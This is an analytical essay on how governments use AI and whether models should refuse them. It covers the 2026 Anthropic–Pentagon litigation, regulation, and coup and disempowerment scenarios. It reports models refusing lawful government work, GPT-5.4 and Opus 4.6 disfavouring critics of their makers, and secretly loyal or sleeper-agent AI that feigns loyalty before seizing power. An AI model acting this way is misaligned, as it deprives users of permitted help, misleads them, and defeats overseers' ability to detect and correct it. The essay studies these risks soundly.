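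Under the proposal, legislatures and courts set the limits, which is a good answer to the worry that unelected companies would set them. Police officers should already refuse illegal orders, and it would be odd to hold their software to a lower standard.

A model may not know whether a government's request is lawful. To refuse to help cancel the humanities grants, it would have had to predict a ruling that came the following year. In Australia, a model without access to the 2014 legal advice might have missed the problem with income averaging. Refusing whenever the law is doubtful will block a good deal of legitimate work, but a model that refused only clearly unlawful requests would probably have allowed both schemes to begin. A sensible compromise would be for the model to ask which law authorises the action and record the answer. That wouldn't stop a determined official, but it would have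 made it harder to start Robodebt without knowing whether it was lawful.

A deeper objection is that the law itself can be harmful. If China's legislature authorised what the Xinjiang platform does, a law-following model would have no legal reason to refuse. Laws may also protect rulers from criticism. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, which reposts an Associated Press story, describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board that asked ten commercial models to write pamphlets criticising political leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse if the leader or government was repressive. Claude, for example, declined to criticise the king of Thailand, where insulting him is a crime. The models may not have been following Thai law, but a model that did would also refuse a Thai user's request.

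### Refusing to help with illegitimate power

The large American developers have adopted a different principle, at least in their written policies. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests whether a model's willingness to help shift power depends on who asks, notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping to concentrate power illegitimately and OpenAI's prohibit eroding civic participation.

In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic notes that people who seized power used to need soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate. It asks Claude to refuse as one of those people might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check it, and whether the action is open or secret. OpenAI's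 equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come above those of the organisation deploying the model, so a ministry that deploys it shouldn't be able to override them.

The three principles would give different results in the cases described so far. The table assumes that a model received each request and could see its purpose.

| Request | Obey the authorised user | Obey the law | Refuse illegitimate power |
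|---|---|---|---|
| Fine every parked car with no registered right to park | Comply | Comply, unless it knows that permit holders are exempt | Comply |
| Average people's incomes and demand the supposed debts | Comply | Refuse, if it knows the law | Probably comply |
| Say which grants relate to DEI, so that officials can cancel them | Comply | Refuse, if it foresees the ruling | Unclear |
| Search other states' cameras for a woman who had an abortion | Comply | Depends on whose law applies | Unclear |
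| List users of a file-sharing app for detention | Comply | Refuse, unless the law changes | Refuse |

The power principle works best in the most extreme case, an attempt to take over the state, where the law may fail. It does little about Robodebt, which, like most administrative harm, didn't help anyone seize power. A model that refuses only to help with coups would still send Robodebt's debt letters.

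The most serious objection is that private companies would be overruling elected governments. Hall asks who gets to decide that a request is authoritarian, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar complaint about Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. The objection is strong when a company dislikes a policy that voters chose and the government is carrying out lawfully. A software supplier has no mandate to stop a government that won an election on a promise to deport more people. The objection is much weaker when the request is to rig the next election or disable the courts, because a government can't appeal to its democratic mandate while removing voters' means of withdrawing it.

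Hall's tests also give reason to doubt that companies would apply the principle to themselves. A version of GPT-5.4 agreed to write guidelines that gave less weight to sources critical of OpenAI, though it warned that this might be viewpoint discrimination. Opus 4.6 added a software feature that gave worse answers to a company's critics.

Free Systems concludes that a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get around a model's principles. Often the official can just use a different model. A ministry whose request Claude refused in July could have tried DeepSeek V3.2, which, going by the leaderboard figures, resisted one request in 103.

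## Who may limit a state's use of AI

A government that dislikes a model's refusals can act against its supplier as well as switch to another model. In February 2026 the United States government tried to bar Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, from all federal work after it refused to drop two limits on how the military could use the model.

On the narrow reading, a state's use of AI is misuse only if the developer objects. Most developers in the cases so far were silent, willing or owned by the state. Anthropic objected openly, so the dispute tests how much a developer's objection can limit what a state does with AI.

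### The contract and the ultimatum

In her ruling of 27 August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin sets out the history of the government's use of Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

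Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and it can't change or switch off a model that the Pentagon has already installed. It would probably learn of a breach only if someone told it.

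In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin points out that the threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential.

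After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal labels followed in the first week of March. The dispute was about what a contract would allow, not anything the Pentagon had been caught doing.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly objected that a supplier makes military policy without a mandate when it adds its own limits to those set by Congress and the courts. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

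This had some basis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a software company to approve an exception. The limits are also hard to apply, because people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance.

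Claude's training gave the Pentagon another reason for concern. Anthropic trains the model to follow principles the company chose, so Claude might refuse an order even if the contract gave the military every term it wanted. At a May hearing in a parallel case before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

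The Pentagon also pointed to an overseas operation during which an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude. Lin gave this less weight than the Pentagon did, because the executive had raised the question with another supplier, there was no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

### Anthropic's case

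Part of Anthropic's argument was that Claude was not reliable enough for these uses. It said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks dependably, and that in mass surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A company can state the limits of its product in this way without claiming authority over the customer who uses it.

Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency lawfully holds travel and purchase records for a million people, and an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's records into a profile. A hundred analysts working 2,000 hours a year would take five years to profile everyone. A model might do it in days without any change in the law, and most of these people would lose the protection that a shortage of analysts had given them.

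The argument about reliability will no longer apply if models become good enough, but the one about the law will hold until the law changes. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it might well have refused even with a perfectly reliable model.

Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This answers much of the complaint about a veto, because a supplier does not control a customer who can leave. The answer would be weaker if every good supplier insisted on the same limits, but Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many others to choose from.

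### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and a different court reviewed each label. The definitions look alike but differ in a few important words:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
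| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Label unlawful, 27 August | Label lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and not at suppliers that openly argue over contract terms, since being stubborn doesn't make a company an adversary of the United States. The government had also dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, because undisputed evidence showed it couldn't.

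Under section 4713, the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude to block tasks it wants to prevent. These restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped work that government users requested. On this view, a supplier can be a security risk because it openly trains its product to refuse some tasks, even if it wishes the government well.

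One known refusal makes the evidence look weaker. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem once it found out. But a refusal can do damage before anyone fixes it, and there is less time to fix one on a battlefield than in a public health office.

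The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement, because the courts also reached opposite conclusions about why the government had acted. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism, which violates the First Amendment. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet two days after the date on that memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had received a fair chance to respond.

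Lin's case also included Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban. The appeals court dealt with a narrower exclusion and was wary of interfering in military matters. In April it had refused to suspend the label while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September the majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must" balance the risks.

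The majority is right that a military can reasonably refuse to depend on software that may decline an order, but this is a better reason not to buy Claude than to declare its maker a security risk. Both laws require the government to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found no sign in her case that the Pentagon had considered any. The Pentagon replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. However, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers also said the section 3252 label would let a contractor use Claude to write software for a national security system, which is a strange thing to allow if the fear is sabotage.

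Neither ruling gives a company the right to limit what a government does with its product. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) notes that Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how its technology may be used are protected speech. Even if Anthropic wins on every claim, it will have established only that a government that rejects its terms may not also punish it for criticising the government.

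### After the September ruling

The label under section 4713 is still in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no evidence of hostility (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

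Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

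### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, accepting use for all lawful purposes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also contained principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. OpenAI said it would also run its own technical safeguards.

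On paper, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have wanted nearly the same limits, but they differ in what happens when the law changes. If Congress authorised a new form of bulk surveillance, a limit that follows existing law would change too, while Anthropic's would stay the same. A critic of Anthropic would call this the main advantage of OpenAI's terms, because elected representatives would decide where the limit lies.

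Lin reports that Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Amodei runs a competitor and had just lost a customer, so he is not a neutral witness. If OpenAI's safeguards work, they could stop a forbidden request that Anthropic, under its own contract, would never have heard about. A promise with some means of enforcement may therefore protect people better than a stronger one without it.

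### Whose permission makes it misuse

Anthropic and the Pentagon can each describe the other's position as one of the two standard dangers. Anthropic can call it misuse when a government uses Claude to watch its own population, while the Pentagon can call a model misaligned if it refuses a lawful order, because the model isn't doing what its operator intends.

The D.C. Circuit judges misuse by the developer's standard but intended performance by the operator's, and it does not remark on the tension between the two. It says that Claude's "potential for misuse" is obvious and describes Anthropic's restrictions as ways to reduce it. It then relies on some of those restrictions to uphold the label, because they left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

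The table applies the four questions to some invented uses of Claude by the Pentagon. It assumes that the surveillance is lawful.

| Case | Intent | Permission | Departure | Remedy | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance under Anthropic's terms | Yes, if the surveillance is a harm | Lawful; against the developer's wishes | No | Block the use, if anyone can see it | Misuse | Misuse, if the surveillance is a harm |
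| The same surveillance under "all lawful uses" | Yes, if the surveillance is a harm | Lawful; developer consents | No | Neither | Neither | Misuse, if the surveillance is a harm |
| Claude collects more than the analyst wanted | No | Authorised use | Yes | Correct the aims | Misalignment, if the cause lies in the model | Misalignment |
| Claude refuses a lawful order | No | Authorised use | Yes for the Pentagon, no for Anthropic | Retrain it or change supplier | Neither, if Anthropic wanted the refusal | Misalignment, by the Pentagon's standard |

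The first two rows describe the same surveillance of the same people. On the narrow reading, this surveillance stops being misuse when the company signs a different contract. A government with enough bargaining power can therefore stop its surveillance from counting as misuse without changing what it does.

The broad reading avoids this, but anyone who adopts it has to decide whether lawful surveillance can be a harm. The Pentagon could reply that Congress has answered that question by permitting such surveillance. That reply is stronger if legislators considered the practice and approved it than if, as Anthropic argued, they never imagined it.

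### California leaves out lawful federal activity

If a company's objection can be bargained away, legislation might be a firmer basis for treating a state's use of AI as dangerous. California's SB 53, which the state enacted in 2025, requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

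- given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer doesn't have to treat the Pentagon's lawful use of its model as a catastrophic risk, even if that use could kill many people.

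The exclusion doesn't cover a Californian police department or a federal agency that breaks the law. It may exist partly because a state legislature has limited power to regulate the federal government. Removing it would extend the law to few of the harms described so far. Robodebt, for example, caused harm over years, and issuing false debts isn't on the law's list.

The word "lawful" causes the same difficulty here as in the Pentagon's contract. Developers must assess risks in advance, but courts often decide much later whether a government acted lawfully, as with the humanities grants. A developer that wants to avoid a fight with its largest customer will be tempted to presume that whatever the government asks for is lawful.

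### Europe regulates the state, with a large gap

The EU's AI Act treats authorised state use of AI as a risk, and bans some uses no matter who permits them. One ban, in force since February 2025, covers AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

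The word "solely" leaves police considerable discretion. The ban would not cover a program that sends patrols to a particular district, because it makes predictions about places, not individuals, although it can still produce the runaway feedback that Ensign and colleagues described. A system that flags drivers for their travel patterns alone would come closer to being banned. Police might argue that a journey is an objective fact, but a journey isn't obviously linked to any crime.

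The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk for many other uses, including deciding on welfare benefits and much of policing and migration control. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, and public bodies must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using most of them. Rotterdam's fraud model would very probably have been classed as high-risk. These rules apply even when nobody has bad intentions and the software follows its instructions, so they fit the Dutch cases better than either "misuse" or "misalignment" does.

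But the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. Discrimination and data protection law apply in the meantime, and the Netherlands already had both when Rotterdam was scoring its welfare recipients.

The Act's larger, permanent gap is that it doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The exemption exists because national security is largely a matter for the member states, but that doesn't make it safe. China describes its Xinjiang platform as a defence against terrorism. If a European government built a similar platform and used it only for national security, the AI Act wouldn't cover it, though human rights law still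 would.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If police also used the platform to look for burglars, that use would fall under the Act. But someone outside the security services would first have to find out about it, and secrecy makes this difficult.

### Governments as thieves and as customers

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which severe risks they watch for and how they will respond. These frameworks mention governments mainly as potential thieves of AI models. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, lists some state-sponsored hackers among those who might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It does not class a government with a valid contract as a threat. It also allows the company to give trusted users a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and a defence ministry could well count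 as trusted.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, also from 2025, is organised by capability instead of by actor. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. This list would cover a ministry that used a model for a cyberattack, but not one that used it to find protesters. Both companies have since revised their safety rules.

The companies' other documents go further. Under Claude's constitution, the model should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and Anthropic's military terms listed two things that its own government might do. The companies have evidently thought about governments as a source of harm, but mostly in their usage policies and model training, where a large customer can also negotiate.

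The safeguards on Claude Gov were also lighter in practice. On the commercial version of Claude, monitoring can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. According to Lin, the monitor on Claude Gov can only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The Pentagon has a good reason for this, since it can hardly let a supplier read classified work.

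## How administrative harm could grow into catastrophe

Robodebt produced unlawful demands against more than 400,000 people, but Australia could put much of it right. The scheme ended, an inquiry published what officials had known, and a court approved compensation. A scheme ten times as large would have done far more harm, but Australia could have ended it in the same way. A catastrophe, in the sense used here, takes away a country's ability to correct the harm. A ruler might seize power that courts and voters can't take back, or ordinary people might gradually lose their influence over the state.

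By that standard, most of the harms described so far differ from catastrophe in kind as well as size. They may still be relevant to catastrophe, because software that lets an agency make accusations with few staff also lets a ruler manage without staff who might object.

### How many people an order needs

Rulers need officers, clerks and guards to arrest people, and any of them can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, notes in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that one per cent of East Germans served as informants, in addition to the full-time secret police.

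Suppose an unlawful order needs n people, and each refuses with probability p, regardless of what the others do. The chance that everyone complies is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 per cent:

| People needed | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 5 | 77% |

The people in the last row are no more obedient than those in the first. There are just fewer of them.

The calculation describes leaks better than refusals. One person with the right documents can expose an operation, as Edward Snowden did with American mass surveillance. But if five officers in a hundred refuse to make arrests, their supervisor still has 95 who will make them. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes its writer's objection to Google selling cloud services to agencies within the Department of Homeland Security, and admits that defying the company did not succeed. The acting chairman's objections did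 not save the humanities grants either.

Independence is also a poor assumption, because people watch what their colleagues do. Suppose all 100 officers follow one respected commander, who refuses 5 per cent of the time. Each officer still refuses 5 per cent of the time, but the chance that all comply is now 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. But when the commander refuses, the ruler loses all 100 officers at once, which could stop the operation.

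Copies of a single AI model are close to this extreme, since they share their training. If that training makes the model refuse firmly, every copy refuses, and the ruler faces a stronger obstacle than any human workforce. If its refusals depend on chance or wording, the ruler can ask again, and the model may not remember the first request. A model that refuses 5 per cent of fresh requests would refuse twice in a row only once in 400 attempts.

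### What happens when soldiers refuse

Researchers have studied refusal mainly among soldiers and police facing uprisings. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. It counts security forces as defecting only if there was a large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders. Among campaigns that met a violent crackdown, defections more than quadrupled the chances of success.

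For nonviolent campaigns alone, the study reports a 46-fold increase in the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The chance itself can't have risen 46-fold in general, because nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time overall. Leaving partial successes aside, if a campaign had a 20 per cent chance of success without defections, a 46-fold increase in the odds would raise it to about 92 per cent.

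That is a very large association, but the data don't show that defections caused the success. They don't record the order of events, and soldiers may abandon a government because they can see it is losing. Defections also occurred in only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that shifts of loyalty among civilians and bureaucrats, which they did not count, may have mattered in other successes, including many of the European revolutions of 1989.

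Later research distinguishes between kinds of refusal. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the existing evidence "limited and mixed". They found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more likely during violent campaigns. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, also include soldiers who stand by instead of carrying out orders to repress. An officer who is afraid to disobey openly can still report that nobody was at home, but software built to complete its tasks would be much less likely to do that.

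How a government organises its security forces greatly affects how likely they are to defect. According to Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in an average country falls from 76 to 14 per cent if its forces are moderately rather than minimally specialised. But *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) found defection more likely where rulers had taken a broad set of measures to protect themselves from their own forces. Both results make sense if dividing forces by task makes them more effective, but dividing them to watch one another causes resentment.

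Refusal can also spread. In an interview for Harvard's Belfer Center, Erica Chenoweth said that the size of a protest matters because large numbers can provoke shifts in loyalty, as happened with Serbia's security forces in 2000. But Chenoweth has also warned in openDemocracy, citing Egypt, that soldiers changing sides doesn't necessarily transform a country.

None of this gives a value of p for a benefits office. People are probably more willing to refuse an order to shoot than an order to post a letter, and Robodebt's letters went out for years. Human refusal may therefore be a weak protection against ordinary administrative harm but an important one against the seizure of a state.

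### An audit with nothing wrong in it

Barak describes a case between these extremes, in which AI agents replace the staff of the US Internal Revenue Service. The agency's leaders could then investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Each agent might be well aligned and still fail to detect that someone had chosen the taxpayer for political reasons because, unlike a human auditor who reads the news, it may have only the information in its task.

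Suppose 200,000 taxpayers have made small errors, and the tax agency can audit 2,000 of them. A minister supplies 2,000 names, all donors to the opposition. Each AI agent opens one file, finds a real error and sends a correct demand. If a tenth of the taxpayers with errors are opposition donors, a random list would have included about 200 donors. But only someone with both the whole list and the donor records could notice the difference. Human auditors might also miss it, though they talk to each other, and one might recognise some names.

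An AI agent that refuses unlawful orders would be little help here, because nothing in its own file looks unlawful. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that relying on a model's character to prevent such abuses is "doomed to fail". Barak also doesn't want AI systems deciding for themselves to leak classified information, which is reasonable, since a model that leaks whenever it suspects a plot would sometimes be wrong. But if models don't leak, replacing the auditors removes a check that the model's good behaviour does not restore.

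### Seizing power with loyal machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument much further in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. They identify three dangers. The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Put together, their scenarios for a head of government run roughly as follows:

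1. A popular president puts AI systems into every ministry and has them give priority to presidential orders, with few checks on legality.
2. Officials resign and journalists protest, but the courts permit the change, and AI takes over the work.
3. Cheap labour lets the government use powers it always had but lacked the staff to exercise, such as prosecuting opponents for offences it normally ignores.
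4. Bodies that should restrain the president, such as the electoral commission, lose their independent staff.
5. The president dissolves the legislature, and a general strike fails because the state no longer depends on the strikers.

The second danger is that AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could replace its researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, and the army could eventually buy systems that would carry out a coup when told to. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but when Forethought published its account of this danger, such deception was basic and easy to detect.

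The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than any other at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. They could use it to break into the systems of a largely automated army or secretly build their own force. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out.

Forethought says these dangers exist whether or not researchers learn to align AI. If they do, the systems can be aligned with the plotters. If they don't, the plotters may succeed with AI that only pretends to be loyal and later takes power from them.

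The account assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, which Forethought wrote in April 2025 was far beyond what then existed. Models have improved greatly since, but the military scenarios also require machines that can replace soldiers. The route through the ministries needs much less advanced technology. In March 2026, Barak thought models could already, or nearly, automate much of the tax agency's work. That route also most closely resembles the cases so far, since Robodebt and the grant cancellations both showed how far a government can go when fewer people examine each case.

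### A state that needs its citizens less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over the state without anyone planning a coup. They argue that states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and run the courts. This dependence may give citizens more control over the state than elections do, though it is less visible.

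AI could weaken the state's dependence on its citizens in several ways. If AI systems do most of the work in an economy, the government can fund itself by taxing the companies that own them. If they do most policing, the government has fewer officers who might disobey. If they draft and interpret the law, citizens may be unable to understand it without help from AI. States would have ordinary reasons to allow each change, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival country.

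In a hypothetical case, a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on ordinary people. If a tenth of them refuse to pay in protest, it loses 8 per cent of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies grow until ordinary people supply only 20 per cent, it loses 2 per cent from the same protest. The government can then ignore the protest more easily, even though it hasn't changed any law on protest.

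Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil money and so depends less on its citizens. Norway counts somewhat against the comparison, because it has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues. However, it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its people still do the country's work and staff its police. The analogy makes the danger plausible, but it doesn't show that an established democracy would stop holding elections or that its elections would stop mattering.

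The usual answer to mass unemployment is for the state to share out the wealth that AI creates. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people more dependent on the state just as the state came to need them less. Meanwhile, each AI system could keep doing exactly what its operator had asked. In the worst case, the state would stop providing what people need to live, and they would have no way to make it resume.

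### The four questions give different answers

A coup has a culprit, while gradual disempowerment may not.

| Case | Intent | Permission | Departure | Remedy | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup with AI loyal to a head of state | Yes | Unlawful; developer may object | No | Correct the aims, if the leader allows it | Misuse only if the developer objects | Misuse |
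| Coup with secretly loyal AI | Yes | Unlawful; ordered by the developer's own chief | No for the executive, yes for the army | Correct the aims, if anyone detects them | Depends on whose intent counts as the developer's | Both |
| Coup through exclusive access | Yes | Unlawful; developer may object | No | Block the plotters' access, if anyone can | Misuse only if the developer objects | Misuse |
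| Gradual disempowerment | No | Authorised use | No | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The broad reading of misuse covers every coup in the table, but the usual defence against misuse could make a coup easier. That defence limits dangerous capabilities to a few trusted users, and the plotters may be among them. A measure that keeps a weapon design from terrorists might, for example, help a president who wants to dissolve parliament. Forethought considers it especially dangerous for only one actor to have such capabilities, and recommends sharing them among several bodies that can watch each other.

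Gradual disempowerment fits DeepMind's category of structural risks much better than a parking fine does, because a single ministry that refused to use AI would not change the pressures on the others. Kulveit and colleagues do call a state "misaligned" when it no longer provides what people want. They are judging the state by what society wants, so it can be misaligned even if every AI system it uses is aligned with its operator.

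Real events might not follow either account. Barak guesses that if the arrival of very advanced AI goes badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of problems that make each other worse. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the government to keep the best models for itself, and a secret race with China ends in war. Some people in that example intend harm and others don't, so a single label for all of it wouldn't be very useful.

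### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will bring sudden catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and most of these uses relied on decades-old statistical methods. They take surveillance and the decline of democracy very seriously, but think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

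Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system that took instructions too literally would fail in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. Amsterdam's welfare score supports this argument, because the city tested it and dropped it. Robodebt is evidence against it, because the scheme ran for more than four years, and for most of that time recipients, rather than the department, paid for its mistakes. They expect market forces to punish poorly controlled AI, but people on benefits can't switch to another welfare office.

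Some of their predictions matter for the coup account, which relies on AI that is much better than people at strategy and persuasion. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They reason that such events depend partly on chance and that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone could.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Some tests have measured persuasion by whether people would donate a £20 bonus to charity, but they object that people often give to charity willingly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also warn against changing one's view of AI's future because of a single model release. If both predictions held, a small group with exclusive access to the best AI would gain less from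 it than Forethought fears. But neither prediction covers hacking, which is one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes.

Slow bureaucracy offers some protection, but only if the executive is slow, rather than the courts and legislatures that check it. Barak observes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive. DOGE cancelled the humanities grants within weeks, but a court did not rule this unlawful until the next year. A faster executive can do more damage before a court rules, even if nobody interferes with the court.

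The courts and elections in these cases survived. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and American judges ruled against the grant cancellations and the arrests in Oregon. This is good evidence that democracies can withstand a lot of administrative harm. But these cases may be a biased sample, because we know most about harms in places where courts and journalists could investigate them. In Xinjiang, outsiders had to rely largely on leaked documents and a copy of an app. Also, none of the democratic governments is known to have used the software in these cases to disable a court or rig an election.

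Google DeepMind's decision to leave structural risks out of its safety plan is also defensible. A developer can train a model to refuse a request but can't keep a parliament independent or make a government depend on its taxpayers. Leaving that work to other institutions is sensible if they take it on. This argument doesn't apply to coups, because developers control whose orders a model puts first and whether anyone checks it for secret loyalties.

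### What would count as escalation

More cases like Robodebt would be evidence of bad administration, but not necessarily of a country losing control over its government. Evidence of escalation would have to address whether people and institutions could still stop the next case.

One useful measure is how many people a government needs for each arrest, audit or detention, especially people with the authority to say no. An agency that automates address checks has lost less protection than one that automates signing detention orders. A second measure is whether contracts or training instructions require AI systems to put a leader's orders above the law.

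An outside auditor could also check who is being targeted. In the tax audit example, an auditor with access to the whole list could find 2,000 donors where about 200 would be expected. Similar comparisons could show whether enforcement falls unusually often on judges, journalists or election officials. Opponents of a government do commit offences, so the auditor has to compare them with other people who made the same errors.

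How officials respond to losing in court is better evidence of escalation than how often they lose. The finding that ICE disobeyed the Oregon injunction is a warning sign, though there is no public evidence that ELITE played a part. It would be much stronger evidence if such breaches became common and the courts could no longer discover them. If agencies obeyed rulings promptly and gave auditors full access to their systems, that would be evidence against escalation.

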